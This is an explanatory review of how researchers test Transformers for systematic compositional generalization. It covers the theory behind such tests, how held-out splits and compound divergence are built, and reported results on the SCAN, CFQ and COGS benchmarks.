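# Testing Transformers for systematic compositional generalization beyond sequence-to-sequence language tasks

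## What systematic generalization is and how a test for it is built

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle something new by combining familiar parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" can understand "brown cat" the first time they hear it. Researchers have tested neural networks for this ability since around 1990. Most recent work is on the Transformer, the kind of network used in today's large language models. The usual test is a sequence-to-sequence task, in which the model reads one string of words and generates another. For example, it might read a command and generate the list of actions that carries it out.

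Low scores on sequence-to-sequence language tests are hard to interpret. A model may fail because it cannot recombine what it has learned, or because it recombines the parts well enough but makes mistakes while writing out a long answer. Tests with other kinds of input, and with answers as short as a single label, help distinguish these two causes.

### Systematicity and productivity

The modern debate began in 1988 with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an essay by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. (Later papers often shorten the pair to "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".) They called this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. They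 contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, in which each entry stands alone. A traveller could memorize "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still be unable to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

They attribute the link between the two sentences about John to compositionality. A sentence gets its meaning from the meanings of its parts and how those parts fit together, and each word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is not much help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

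From this the two drew the more controversial conclusion that the mind must contain structured representations, which the neural networks of their day lacked. A network might happen to handle both sentences, but nothing in its design would guarantee it. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that most tests since then measure only whether a model behaves systematically, not what its internal representations look like.

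Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same pattern outside language, in perception and in animals. It would be odd if a creature could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could not learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

Productivity is a separate property from systematicity. Speakers can build sentences of any length from a finite vocabulary, so a productive learner can go beyond the length or depth of anything it has seen before. Fodor and Pylyshyn kept the two properties apart because productivity, unlike systematicity, relies on the idealization that human abilities are unbounded. Nobody utters an infinitely long sentence, so a critic can reject that assumption. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) test the two properties separately in *Compositionality decomposed*. They test systematicity on pairs of words that the model has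 seen separately but never together, and productivity by training the model on shorter sequences and testing it on longer ones.

Testers often use length as a stand-in for both, which can mislead. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained Transformers to find a series of moves that turns one six-by-six board of digits into another. Their largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out problems but only 55.3% of a second set, which they built so that moves would often cancel or hide one another's effects. The gap remained on problems with reference solutions no longer than those in training, so extra length cannot fully explain it.

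### Hadley's three levels

New combinations also differ in how new they are. The computer scientist Robert Hadley sorted them into three levels in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992) and revised the levels slightly in 1994.

A network is weakly systematic if it can process new sentences in which every word appears in a position it occupied in training. For example, a weakly systematic network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should be able to process "Mary loves John", because the training sentences include Mary as a subject and John as an object.

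Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside other sentences. A quasi-systematic network can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" if its training data contain sentences with the same structure and simple sentences that use each word of the inner clause in the same position, as "Jane saw Tom" does for "saw" and "Tom".

Strong systematicity means handling a word in a position where it never appeared in training. In Hadley's example, a girl at the zoo asks what an otter is. Her mother points and says "this is an otter", and the girl soon says that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard the word as a subject. The 1994 version of the definition also requires this ability in embedded sentences.

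The levels are useful because a high score may be evidence only for the lowest one. Hadley discussed a network by Mark St. John and James McClelland that assigned meanings to simple active and passive sentences. Ten nouns and ten verbs gave 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and correctly interpreted 97% of the other 250. But Hadley pointed out that a given noun fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so it would be new to that position only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences. St. John and McClelland seem to have chosen the test sentences at random, which makes this almost impossible. The network had almost certainly seen every word in every position during training, so its score was evidence only of weak systematicity.

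Vegner and colleagues also conjecture that a weakly systematic model would not be productive at all, because a sentence of unseen length always puts at least one word in a new position.

### The held-out split

Hadley's calculation is also a good argument against choosing test examples at random. In a deliberate test, the researcher lists the parts (words, colours, actions) and the rules for combining them, then removes every example of some combinations from the training data. The researcher also checks that each part of these held-out combinations still occurs in training, in some other combination. After training, the researcher compares the model's score on an in-distribution test, which uses new examples of the combinations it trained on, with its score on an out-of-distribution test, which uses the held-out combinations. The rule that divides the examples between training and test is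 called the split.

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, state the central condition formally. Let G stand for the combination of attributes that determines the right answer. The support of a distribution is the set of all values to which it gives a probability above zero. The training and test supports over combinations must have no member in common:

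supp P_train(G) ∩ supp P_test(G) = ∅

The rules that turn attributes into inputs and answers must also stay the same in training and test, but this alone does not guarantee that the parts are familiar. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, also require every part and every rule in the test set to occur in the training set. When Camposampiero and colleagues dropped the requirement of familiar parts and tested image models on attribute values missing from training, no model generalized properly on any dataset, although almost every model was perfect on the in-distribution test. A split that removes a part altogether therefore measures something other than systematic generalization.

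Some papers use a looser condition. *AnyGoal* (2026), which studies networks that predict how an action will change a physical scene, requires only that the test contain some combinations outside the training support. That is a reasonable definition of a shift in the data, but the average score on such a test mixes results on old and new combinations.

Suppose a model has to name the colour and shape of a single object in a picture. There are three colours and three shapes, and the researcher withholds two of the nine combinations from training.

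| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | withheld | training | training |
| Square | training | training | training |
| Triangle | training | training | withheld |

Training leaves out red circles but includes red squares, red triangles, blue circles and green circles. It also leaves out green triangles but includes green and triangles in other combinations. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) has a similar example, in which a learner has to understand "red circle" after seeing "red square" and "blue circle".

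Suppose a model has memorized pairs. It can give only seven answers, one for each training cell, and "red circle" is not among them. Given a picture of a red circle, it outputs the stored answer that fits best, perhaps "red square" or "blue circle". A second model, which has learned to classify colour and shape separately, answers "red circle". Both models can score 100% on new pictures of the seven trained combinations, so the in-distribution test does not distinguish between them. On the withheld pair, the second model scores 100% and the first scores zero under exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right.

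Other ways of scoring make the difference harder to see. If each attribute is scored separately, the memorizing model gets 50% on the withheld pair, because it always gets one of the two attributes right. If the test covers all nine cells equally, as the looser condition would allow, the model gets seven out of nine, or 78%, which looks like decent generalization even though the model doesn't generalize at all.

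The choice of which cells to withhold also matters. If the researcher withheld red circles and red squares, red would still pass the check, but it would appear in training only on triangles. The training data would then not determine whether the word "red" refers to the colour or to red triangles. Even a perfect score on this table would show only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense, because the colour always fills the inside of a shape in both training and the test.

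Real language makes each of these steps harder. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) notes that a model that does badly on natural sentences may have missed the compositional structure or one of the many other regularities that obscure it. A good score is also ambiguous, since Hupkes and colleagues warn that memory and rough heuristics may be enough to produce it. Most tests therefore use small artificial languages or simple generated scenes. Artificial data also give the researcher exposure control, meaning knowledge of exactly what the model saw in training, whereas it is hard to guarantee that a combination is new to a large model trained on much of the internet.

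### Transformers and their answers

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the Transformer and used it to translate between languages. A Transformer works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or patches of an image. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens.

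For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It multiplies the token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. When it updates "circle" in the phrase "a red circle beside a blue square", a trained network can thus give a large weight to "red" and a small one to "blue". Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

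Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and softmax produces the weights. d is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by the square root of d keeps the products from growing too large. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network adds position information to each token at the start.

The original Transformer has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, every token can draw on every other token of the input. The decoder produces the answer one token at a time, and each token can draw only on the input and the part of the answer already produced. A model with both halves is called an encoder-decoder model. An encoder-only model reads the whole input and outputs one or more labels, such as "yes", or "red" and "circle". A decoder-only model treats the question and answer as one sequence and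 extends it token by token. Most large language models are decoder-only.

A model that writes its answer token by token is usually trained with teacher forcing, which means it learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. At test time, it must continue from its own earlier tokens, including any errors. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this mismatch exposure bias, and it does not affect models that predict labels instead of writing answers.

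Fu and Liu use the command "jump twice and turn left", whose correct answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN. Suppose a model writes LTURN too early, after a single JUMP. Its training contained no example of how to continue this command's answer after that start. It may stop there or add the missing JUMP at the end. Either way, the answer is wrong, even if the model had correctly learned what "twice" does to "jump".

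The effect is measurable in current models. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, using 1,000 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The researchers added up the differences between the two models' predictions, once with the correct text as context and once with the smaller model's own text. The second total moved further from the first as the response grew longer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) offers the explanation that teacher forcing trains a model as if all earlier steps were correct, so the model builds on any mistake it makes. It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) cites earlier work in which language models recovered from some of their own errors.

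Exact match counts an answer with any wrong token as a failure, so long answers would be at a disadvantage even without exposure bias. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it writes a 10-token answer without error about 90% of the time and a 50-token answer only about 61% of the time.

Fu and Liu give a rough idea of how much the training method matters. They took two language models trained in the usual token-by-token way and trained them further with rewards for the finished answer. Exact-match scores rose on all four of their language benchmarks, by less than seven percentage points in nearly every setting. The largest gain, 11.6 points, came on a test with longer outputs than in training, where the model still got fewer than a quarter of the answers right. The large gain on longer outputs fits the idea that token-by-token training hurts long answers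 most, though the new method changed more than exposure bias.

A score for systematic generalization therefore depends on more than the choice of held-out combinations. Tests also differ in the kind of input, the form of the answer and the architecture of the model. Fu and Liu's models read and generate text. Qi and colleagues' encoder-decoder models read a pair of boards and generate a list of moves. Camposampiero and colleagues' image classifiers assign labels to pictures.

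## SCAN and CFQ: translating commands and questions

SCAN and CFQ are among the best-known tests of compositional generalization. In SCAN, a model translates a short command such as "jump twice" into a list of actions. In CFQ, it translates a question, often about films and the people who made them, into a database query. A standard Transformer trained from scratch on either gets nearly every answer right on an in-distribution test, but at most about a fifth right on the hardest out-of-distribution tests. On SCAN, much of this gap depends on details of the data and the model.

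### SCAN and its splits

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN to test recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and dominated machine translation before the Transformer. Its commands use 13 English words, and the answers use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

A small grammar generates all the commands. The simplest phrases are the four verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump". These verbs and "turn" can also be followed by "left" or "right", either alone or preceded by "opposite" or "around", which gives another 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 phrases. Each of the 34 phrases can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 clauses. A command is either one clause or two clauses joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

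Every word contributes to the answer in a fixed way. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, and "jump around left" means turning left and then jumping, with both actions repeated four times. "After" reverses the order of the two clauses. For example, the correct answer to "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

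Lake and Baroni trained 180 networks of different sizes and designs and scored them by exact match. On the random split, which puts 80% of the commands in the training set, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. As with the network that Hadley discussed, this is weak evidence of systematicity because the test examples were chosen at random. Even when the training set held only 2% of the commands, every clause in the test set also appeared in the training set, eight times on average.

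The length split puts commands that need up to 22 actions in the training set and commands that need 24 to 48 in the test set. The best network scored 20.8%. Its score rose to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni forced it to output exactly the right number of actions, so part of its difficulty was stopping at the right point.

In the "add jump" split, the training set contains the one-word command "jump" and all the commands without that word. The test set contains the other 7,706 commands, such as "jump twice". Success requires strong systematicity in Hadley's sense, since the network has to interpret "jump" in positions where it has never seen the word. The best network scored 1.2%.

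The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute this to the training data, where LTURN appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appears only in the answer to "jump". Consistent with this, they found differences in the network's internal vectors, which they compared by cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones). The training command closest to "run" was "look", at 0.73. The one closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run". Its score on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% when the training set included eight longer "jump" commands, and to 88.4% when it included 32.

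*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up with new splits, reached the same conclusion. One split, "around right", tests models on commands such as "jump around right" after training them on "jump around left" and "walk right".

The standard Transformer did not improve on these early scores under the same conditions. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) trained one from scratch on SCAN. It scored 100% on the random split, 0.1% on "add jump" and 0% on the length split.

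### What the SCAN scores depend on

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) showed in *Jump to better conclusions* that a network can do well on parts of SCAN with a very simple method. A recurrent decoder normally receives its previous action as an input when it chooses the next one. They removed this input, and the network still scored 100% on the random split. On the "turn left" split, the score of one type of network rose from 59.1% to 90.8%.

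Bastings and colleagues attribute this to the lack of structure in SCAN's answers. A network can move through the command phrase by phrase, writing out the actions for each. To check this, they reversed the task in NACS, where the model reads a list of actions and writes a command that would produce it. Four left turns could come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and a model that has started writing one of these must keep track of which one to finish it. On the random split of NACS, the intact network scored 99.8% and the network with the cut connection scored 51.2%.

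This criticism does not apply to "add jump", where none of their networks scored above 12.5%. A network that does not receive its earlier actions as input cannot carry errors forward from them, yet it did no better on the length split (17.8%, against 18.1% for the intact network). Something other than exposure bias must therefore explain most of the failures on long answers, at least in recurrent networks.

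SCAN also has very few verbs. Apart from "jump", a model sees only "walk", "look" and "run" in longer commands, and it can get all of these commands right by learning each verb separately. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) therefore added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action. It kept the training set no larger, still showed "jump" only once, and left the test set unchanged. A standard Transformer's scores rose with the number of verbs until they were nearly perfect.

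The result also held for several new words at once. When 100 verbs appeared in longer training commands and ten others, including "jump", appeared only alone, the best Transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right. The vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as their number grew, so this model, unlike Lake and Baroni's, grouped "jump" with them.

The extra verbs help only if the model is trained on examples of their use. Patel and colleagues' Transformer still struggled when most of the verbs appeared in just one longer command each. When the examples were spread evenly over many verbs, about 2,000 of them were enough for a high score, less than a fifth of the original number.

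In another experiment, they trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then trained it further on the original SCAN data. It did badly on "add jump" when all its weights could change, but was nearly perfect when they froze everything except the word vectors and the output layer. The frozen model kept the general rules from its earlier training and only had to fit the new word into them. Ordinary training on three verbs seems to overwrite those rules.

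A score near zero on the original split is therefore weak evidence that a Transformer cannot apply a rule to a new word. It shows that the model has only a weak bias toward general rules when a separate rule for each verb would also fit its data. People generalize in such cases, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, and so do networks designed to. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports nearly perfect results on new SCAN verbs from a Transformer with two vectors for each word, one for its role in the command and one for the action it stands for.

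In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for similar effects in the model's design, starting with the length split. A decoder marks the end of its answer with an end-of-sequence token, and the standard Transformer has a vector for each absolute position. If no training answer has more than 22 actions, the model can learn to stop around position 22 regardless of the command.

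They replaced absolute positions with relative ones, which encode only how far apart two tokens are. Before scaling and softmax, the attention score between tokens i and j becomes

A(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·r(i−j) + u·kⱼ + v·r(i−j)

Here qᵢ is the query of token i and kⱼ is the key of token j. The vector r(i−j) depends only on the distance between the two tokens, and u and v are learned vectors shared by all pairs. The formula does not distinguish the 5th action from the 25th by their absolute positions. Csordás and colleagues also tried a Universal Transformer, which uses the same weights in every layer, so an operation learned for one layer is available in all of them.

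They then varied the longest answer allowed in training. The table gives the median exact-match score of five runs.

| Longest answer in training (actions) | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer, absolute positions | 0% | 4% | 19% | 29% | 30% |
| Standard Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 12% | 31% | 61% | 100% |
| Universal Transformer, absolute positions | 2% | 5% | 14% | 21% | 26% |
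| Universal Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 12% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

The best model scored 100% when training examples were limited to 26 actions, but only 20% with SCAN's original limit of 22. The gap matters because a clause such as "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so a limit of 22 removes every clause of this kind from the training set. Such clauses occur in 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands, which matches Csordás and colleagues' figure of 80% for test commands with missing combinations. A model that failed on all of these commands and got all the others right would score 20%, as both models with relative positions did.

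SCAN's length split is thus largely a test of systematicity, although researchers usually treat it as a test of productivity. With a length limit of 26, several hundred training commands contain the missing kind of clause, and the remaining difficulty is mostly length, which relative positions and shared weights were enough to overcome.

In-distribution tests would not have revealed any of this, because with a limit of 26, all four models scored 100% on new commands of familiar length. Csordás and colleagues warn that researchers often use such scores to choose a model's settings or decide when to stop training, even though the scores reach 100% too early to separate good choices from bad ones.

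Csordás and colleagues found similar effects on PCFG SET, which Hupkes and colleagues built to test systematicity and productivity. Its tasks are operations on lists. For example, the correct answer to "reverse copy O14 O4 C12" is C12 O4 O14. Hupkes and colleagues also used it to test whether a model treats synonyms alike, works out the parts of an expression locally, and favours rules over exceptions. Their Transformer scored 50% on the productivity test. Csordás and colleagues reached 65% mainly by training for about nine times as long, and 85% with a Universal Transformer and relative positions. The same steps raised the systematicity score from 72% to 87% and then to 96%.

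### CFQ and compound divergence

SCAN's designers chose its splits using their intuitions about which combinations are hard. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a numerical measure meant to apply to any split, along with CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 English questions. Each question comes with a query in the database language SPARQL for Freebase, a large public database of facts. A simple example is "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name. Harder questions combine several verbs, adjectives and clauses. CFQ's generator uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN.

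Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules "atoms" and the ways they combine "compounds". In their example, the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets contain the same verbs, names and question patterns, but in different combinations.

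A good split, on this view, keeps the atoms as similar as possible and makes the compounds as different as possible. Let p be the share of an atom or compound in the training set and q its share in the test set. The two measures are

atom divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.5 q^0.5

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 q^0.9

The first sum runs over all atoms and the second over a large selection of compounds. Keysers and colleagues give less weight to a compound that usually occurs inside the same larger one, to avoid counting it twice. Each measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

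A toy version has only two question patterns and two verbs. Half the test questions have the form "Who produced ...?" and the other half "Did ... direct ...?". The table shows four possible training sets.

| "Who directed" | "Did ... produce" | "Who produced" | "Did ... direct" | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.21 |
| 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.37 |
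| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Each pattern and each verb makes up half of every set, so the atom divergence is always 0. For the second row, the compound divergence is 1 − 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9), or about 0.21. If both exponents were 0.5, it would be 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose a small exponent for p because they consider whether a compound occurs in training at all more important than how often it does. If just one training question in a hundred uses the test's combinations, the compound divergence falls from 1 to 0.37.

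To build a split, a program adds questions to the training and test sets one at a time, choosing each so that the two divergences stay close to their targets. Keysers and colleagues made three splits of CFQ, which they call maximum compound divergence splits, with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Splitting CFQ by question or query length gave a compound divergence below 0.2.

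The Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.5% on a random split to an average of 17.9% on the three maximum-divergence splits, even though it had about 96,000 training examples. A recurrent network fell to 14.9% and a Universal Transformer to 18.9%. Splits with intermediate divergence gave scores between these extremes. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, and differences in length for at most 22%. Accuracy on SCAN also fell as divergence increased, but it stayed near 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 before dropping, reaching 1.1% for the Transformer at the maximum.

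The position changes that helped so much on SCAN had little effect on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, where all four of Csordás and colleagues' models averaged 20%. On CFQ's split by query length, their Universal Transformer with relative positions scored 81%, against 57% for the standard model.

The most common error in CFQ was to leave something out of the query. Given a question about a "female Spanish film producer", for example, the best model omitted "female". A model could make such an error while reading the question or while writing the query, and the score does not show which. Researchers have since recast CFQ as a parsing task, in which the model does not write a query.

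Later work applied compound divergence to other models and data. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell as divergence rose in architectures designed for compositional generalization and in T5, a pretrained language model. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapted the method to questions written by people, which have no known generating rules. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applied it to videos, with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes as the atoms. However, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* reports that Transformers did better when divergence was higher.

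### Whether the tests agree

Sun and colleagues checked whether models that do well on one of these tests also tend to do well on the others, as they should if all the tests measure the same ability. They trained four models from scratch (a Transformer, two recurrent networks and a system designed for compositional tasks) and fine-tuned two pretrained ones, T5 and BART. They used 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS (where the task is to turn sentences into logical forms), and two sets of database questions written by people, GeoQuery and Spider. The 18 included SCAN's maximum-divergence splits but no CFQ splits.

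For each pair of splits, they compared the two rankings of the approaches with Kendall's tau. This statistic is the number of pairs of approaches in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.22. Six approaches form 15 pairs, so this is roughly the value for two rankings with nine pairs in the same order and six in the opposite order.

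Some disagreement is due to chance, since the same model can score differently when retrained. When Sun and colleagues compared each split with itself across repeated runs, agreement averaged only 0.76, so they counted 0.7 or more as high. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, and several of these paired an in-distribution split with an out-of-distribution one.

Different splits of the same dataset agreed slightly better (0.38) than splits of the same type on different datasets (0.32). Length splits agreed especially badly, averaging 0.16, so a good score on longer answers in one dataset is weak evidence of a good score on longer answers in another. Splits of human-written data agreed best, at 0.54, and SCAN agreed least with the other datasets.

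Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.026) between the average score on a pair of splits and how closely the two splits agreed in ranking the approaches. This suggests that the low figures don't come mainly from tests on which every model scores near zero, where the ranking is mostly noise. Each rank correlation is based on only six approaches, though, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

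Pretraining complicates the comparison. T5 scored 95.0% on "add jump" and BART scored 0.4%, and both had been trained on a great deal of English before SCAN, so "jump" was not a new word for either. To measure the effect of this earlier training, Sun and colleagues replaced words in SCAN's "turn left" split and in GeoQuery with made-up strings. The pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, but those of models trained from scratch did not. Part of a pretrained model's score on these tests therefore reflects what it learned about English words in pretraining.

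### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table compares two recent results with earlier ones. The CFQ column gives the average over the three maximum-divergence splits. A dash means the work reports no comparable score.

| Work | Model | SCAN "add jump" | SCAN length | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni | best recurrent network for each split | 1.2% | 20.8% | – |
| Keysers and colleagues | Transformer | – | – | 17.9% |
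| Csordás and colleagues | Universal Transformer, relative positions | – | 20% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues | T5, pretrained | 95.0% | 14.1% | – |
| Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) | small Transformer with templates | 47.8% | – | – |
| Fu and Liu (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning | – | 23.4% | 83.9% |

Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, changed the Transformer's input but not the model itself. Their program finds recurring templates in the training commands and replaces the words that vary with numbered slots. The model can then translate a template without being given the verb that fills it, and the program puts the action back afterwards. This raised the score on "add jump" to 47.8%, but the score on "around right" was only about 20%. Some errors arise because the program treats different patterns as the same, such as "turn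 around right" and "walk around right", whose answers have four and eight actions.

Fu and Liu's May 2026 study used two language models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the reinforcement-learning stage, which follows ordinary fine-tuning, the model writes eight answers to each command and receives a reward for each. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the model more likely to write the answers that score above zero. If two of the eight answers are right and the reward is 1 or 0, the right answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that command. Fu and Liu also tried a version that gives partial credit for using the right actions and for arranging them in the right pattern.

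The largest gain was on SCAN's length split, where Llama scored 11.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.5% with the simple reward and 23.4% with partial credit. Most of its wrong answers must have been close, because the pattern of actions was correct in 92% of positions on average. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model's choice among answers it could already produce. When Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts per command, the model solved 23.8% of commands before reinforcement learning and 24.4% after.

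Those figures are not far above 20%, the share of test commands without a clause like "jump around left thrice". The missing clauses may still be the main obstacle, but Fu and Liu break down their results only by answer length, which cannot show whether they are.

Fu and Liu's models scored far higher than earlier models on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits. Llama averaged 81.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 83.9% after reinforcement learning with partial credit, and Qwen went from 78.7% to 80.8%. Most of the improvement over the 20% of 2021 therefore came before reinforcement learning. Both models are much larger than the earlier ones and had trained on huge amounts of text. That text may have included similar questions and queries, or even parts of CFQ itself, which has been public for years. Fu and Liu did not control for this exposure, so we cannot tell from the higher scores how much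 the models' ability to recombine familiar parts has improved. Current systems may score higher still, since both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

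## COGS: turning sentences into logical forms

A low score on SCAN or CFQ gives little idea of which kinds of sentence a model cannot handle, because SCAN's commands cover very little of English and CFQ's hardest splits come from a numerical measure. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) has 21 separate test cases, each checking one generalization that English speakers make easily. The Transformers in the study did well on some cases that put a familiar word in a new position, but scored zero on the three that combine familiar phrases into new structures. Researchers have attributed the failures to the architecture, the unfairness of the task, the notation of the answers and a lack of variety in the training data. The evidence is strongest for the last two, though neither explains all the failures.

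### The cake on the plate

In COGS, a model reads an English sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. The logical form of "Noah ate the cake on the plate" is

`*cake(x3); *plate(x6); eat.agent(x1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x1, x3) AND cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)`

Each x stands for a thing or an event, numbered by the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero. "Cake" is word 3, so the cake is x3, and the eating is x1. The agent is whoever acts, and the theme is whatever the action affects. The label "nmod" marks a phrase that modifies a noun, and an asterisk stands for "the".

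In the training sentences, only objects contain a prepositional phrase such as "on the plate". The test moves these longer noun phrases into the subject, as in "The cake on the plate burned":

`*cake(x1); *plate(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

The training data contain many subjects and many nouns with prepositional phrases, but no subjects with prepositional phrases (the "cake case"). Kim and Linzen call this structural generalization because the structure is new, not just the words in it. In the other two structural cases, which test productivity, the training sentences nest clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") or prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table...") up to two levels deep, and the test sentences nest them three to twelve levels deep.

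The remaining 18 cases are lexical, meaning that a word appears in a familiar structure where the model has never seen it. "Hedgehog" is only a subject in training and only an object in the test, sometimes inside an embedded clause, as Hadley's strong systematicity requires. "Shark" appears in training only as a single word paired with its meaning. "Cobra" is the subject of "helped" in training and of "froze" in the test, where the model has to label it as a theme rather than an agent.

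A grammar with 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs generates the sentences. All 21 cases share a training set of 24,155 examples, which includes only one example for each word that a lexical case depends on. The test set has 1,000 sentences for each case.

Kim and Linzen trained a small Transformer from scratch five times. It averaged 96% exact match on the in-distribution test and 35% on the 21 cases. Scores on the lexical cases ranged from 0% to 99%, and scores on all three structural cases were 0%. With 100 examples for each restricted word, the overall score rose to 63%, but the structural scores stayed at 0%. Csordás and colleagues raised the overall score to 81% by changing the model's training and design, but it still scored 0% on all three structural cases. A model that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 86%, so a high average does not rule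 out complete failure on the structural cases.

The two nesting cases combine new structures with greater length, and in 90% of the errors on them, the model's output ended too early. Even without new structures, the Transformer got only 13% of in-distribution sentences right when the answer had more than 95 tokens. The cake case avoids this problem because its training and test sentences are equally long.

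### The architecture

Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, argue that sequence-to-sequence models in general have this weakness. They fine-tuned the pretrained models BART and T5 on COGS, and both scored 0% on the cake case. They compared these with structure-aware models, which have some knowledge of language built in. Two of the structure-aware models predict a tree for the sentence and then compute the meaning from the tree. These two scored 78% and 93% on the cake case and at least 99% on nesting.

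Yao and Koller tested whether logical forms were the problem by replacing them with either a syntax tree written as a string or a list of parts of speech. The table shows the scores on the cake case.

| Answer | BART | T5 | Best structure-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Syntax tree | 0% | 5% | 84% |
| Parts of speech | 0% | 0% | 92% |

The structure-aware "model" for parts of speech gives each word the tag it had most often in training. T5 could have done the same, but it tagged "on" as a verb in "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". In its logical form for that sentence, T5 made the tray the theme of the screaming. It seems to have fit the sentence to the pattern it learned in training, with a short subject, a verb and a longer object.

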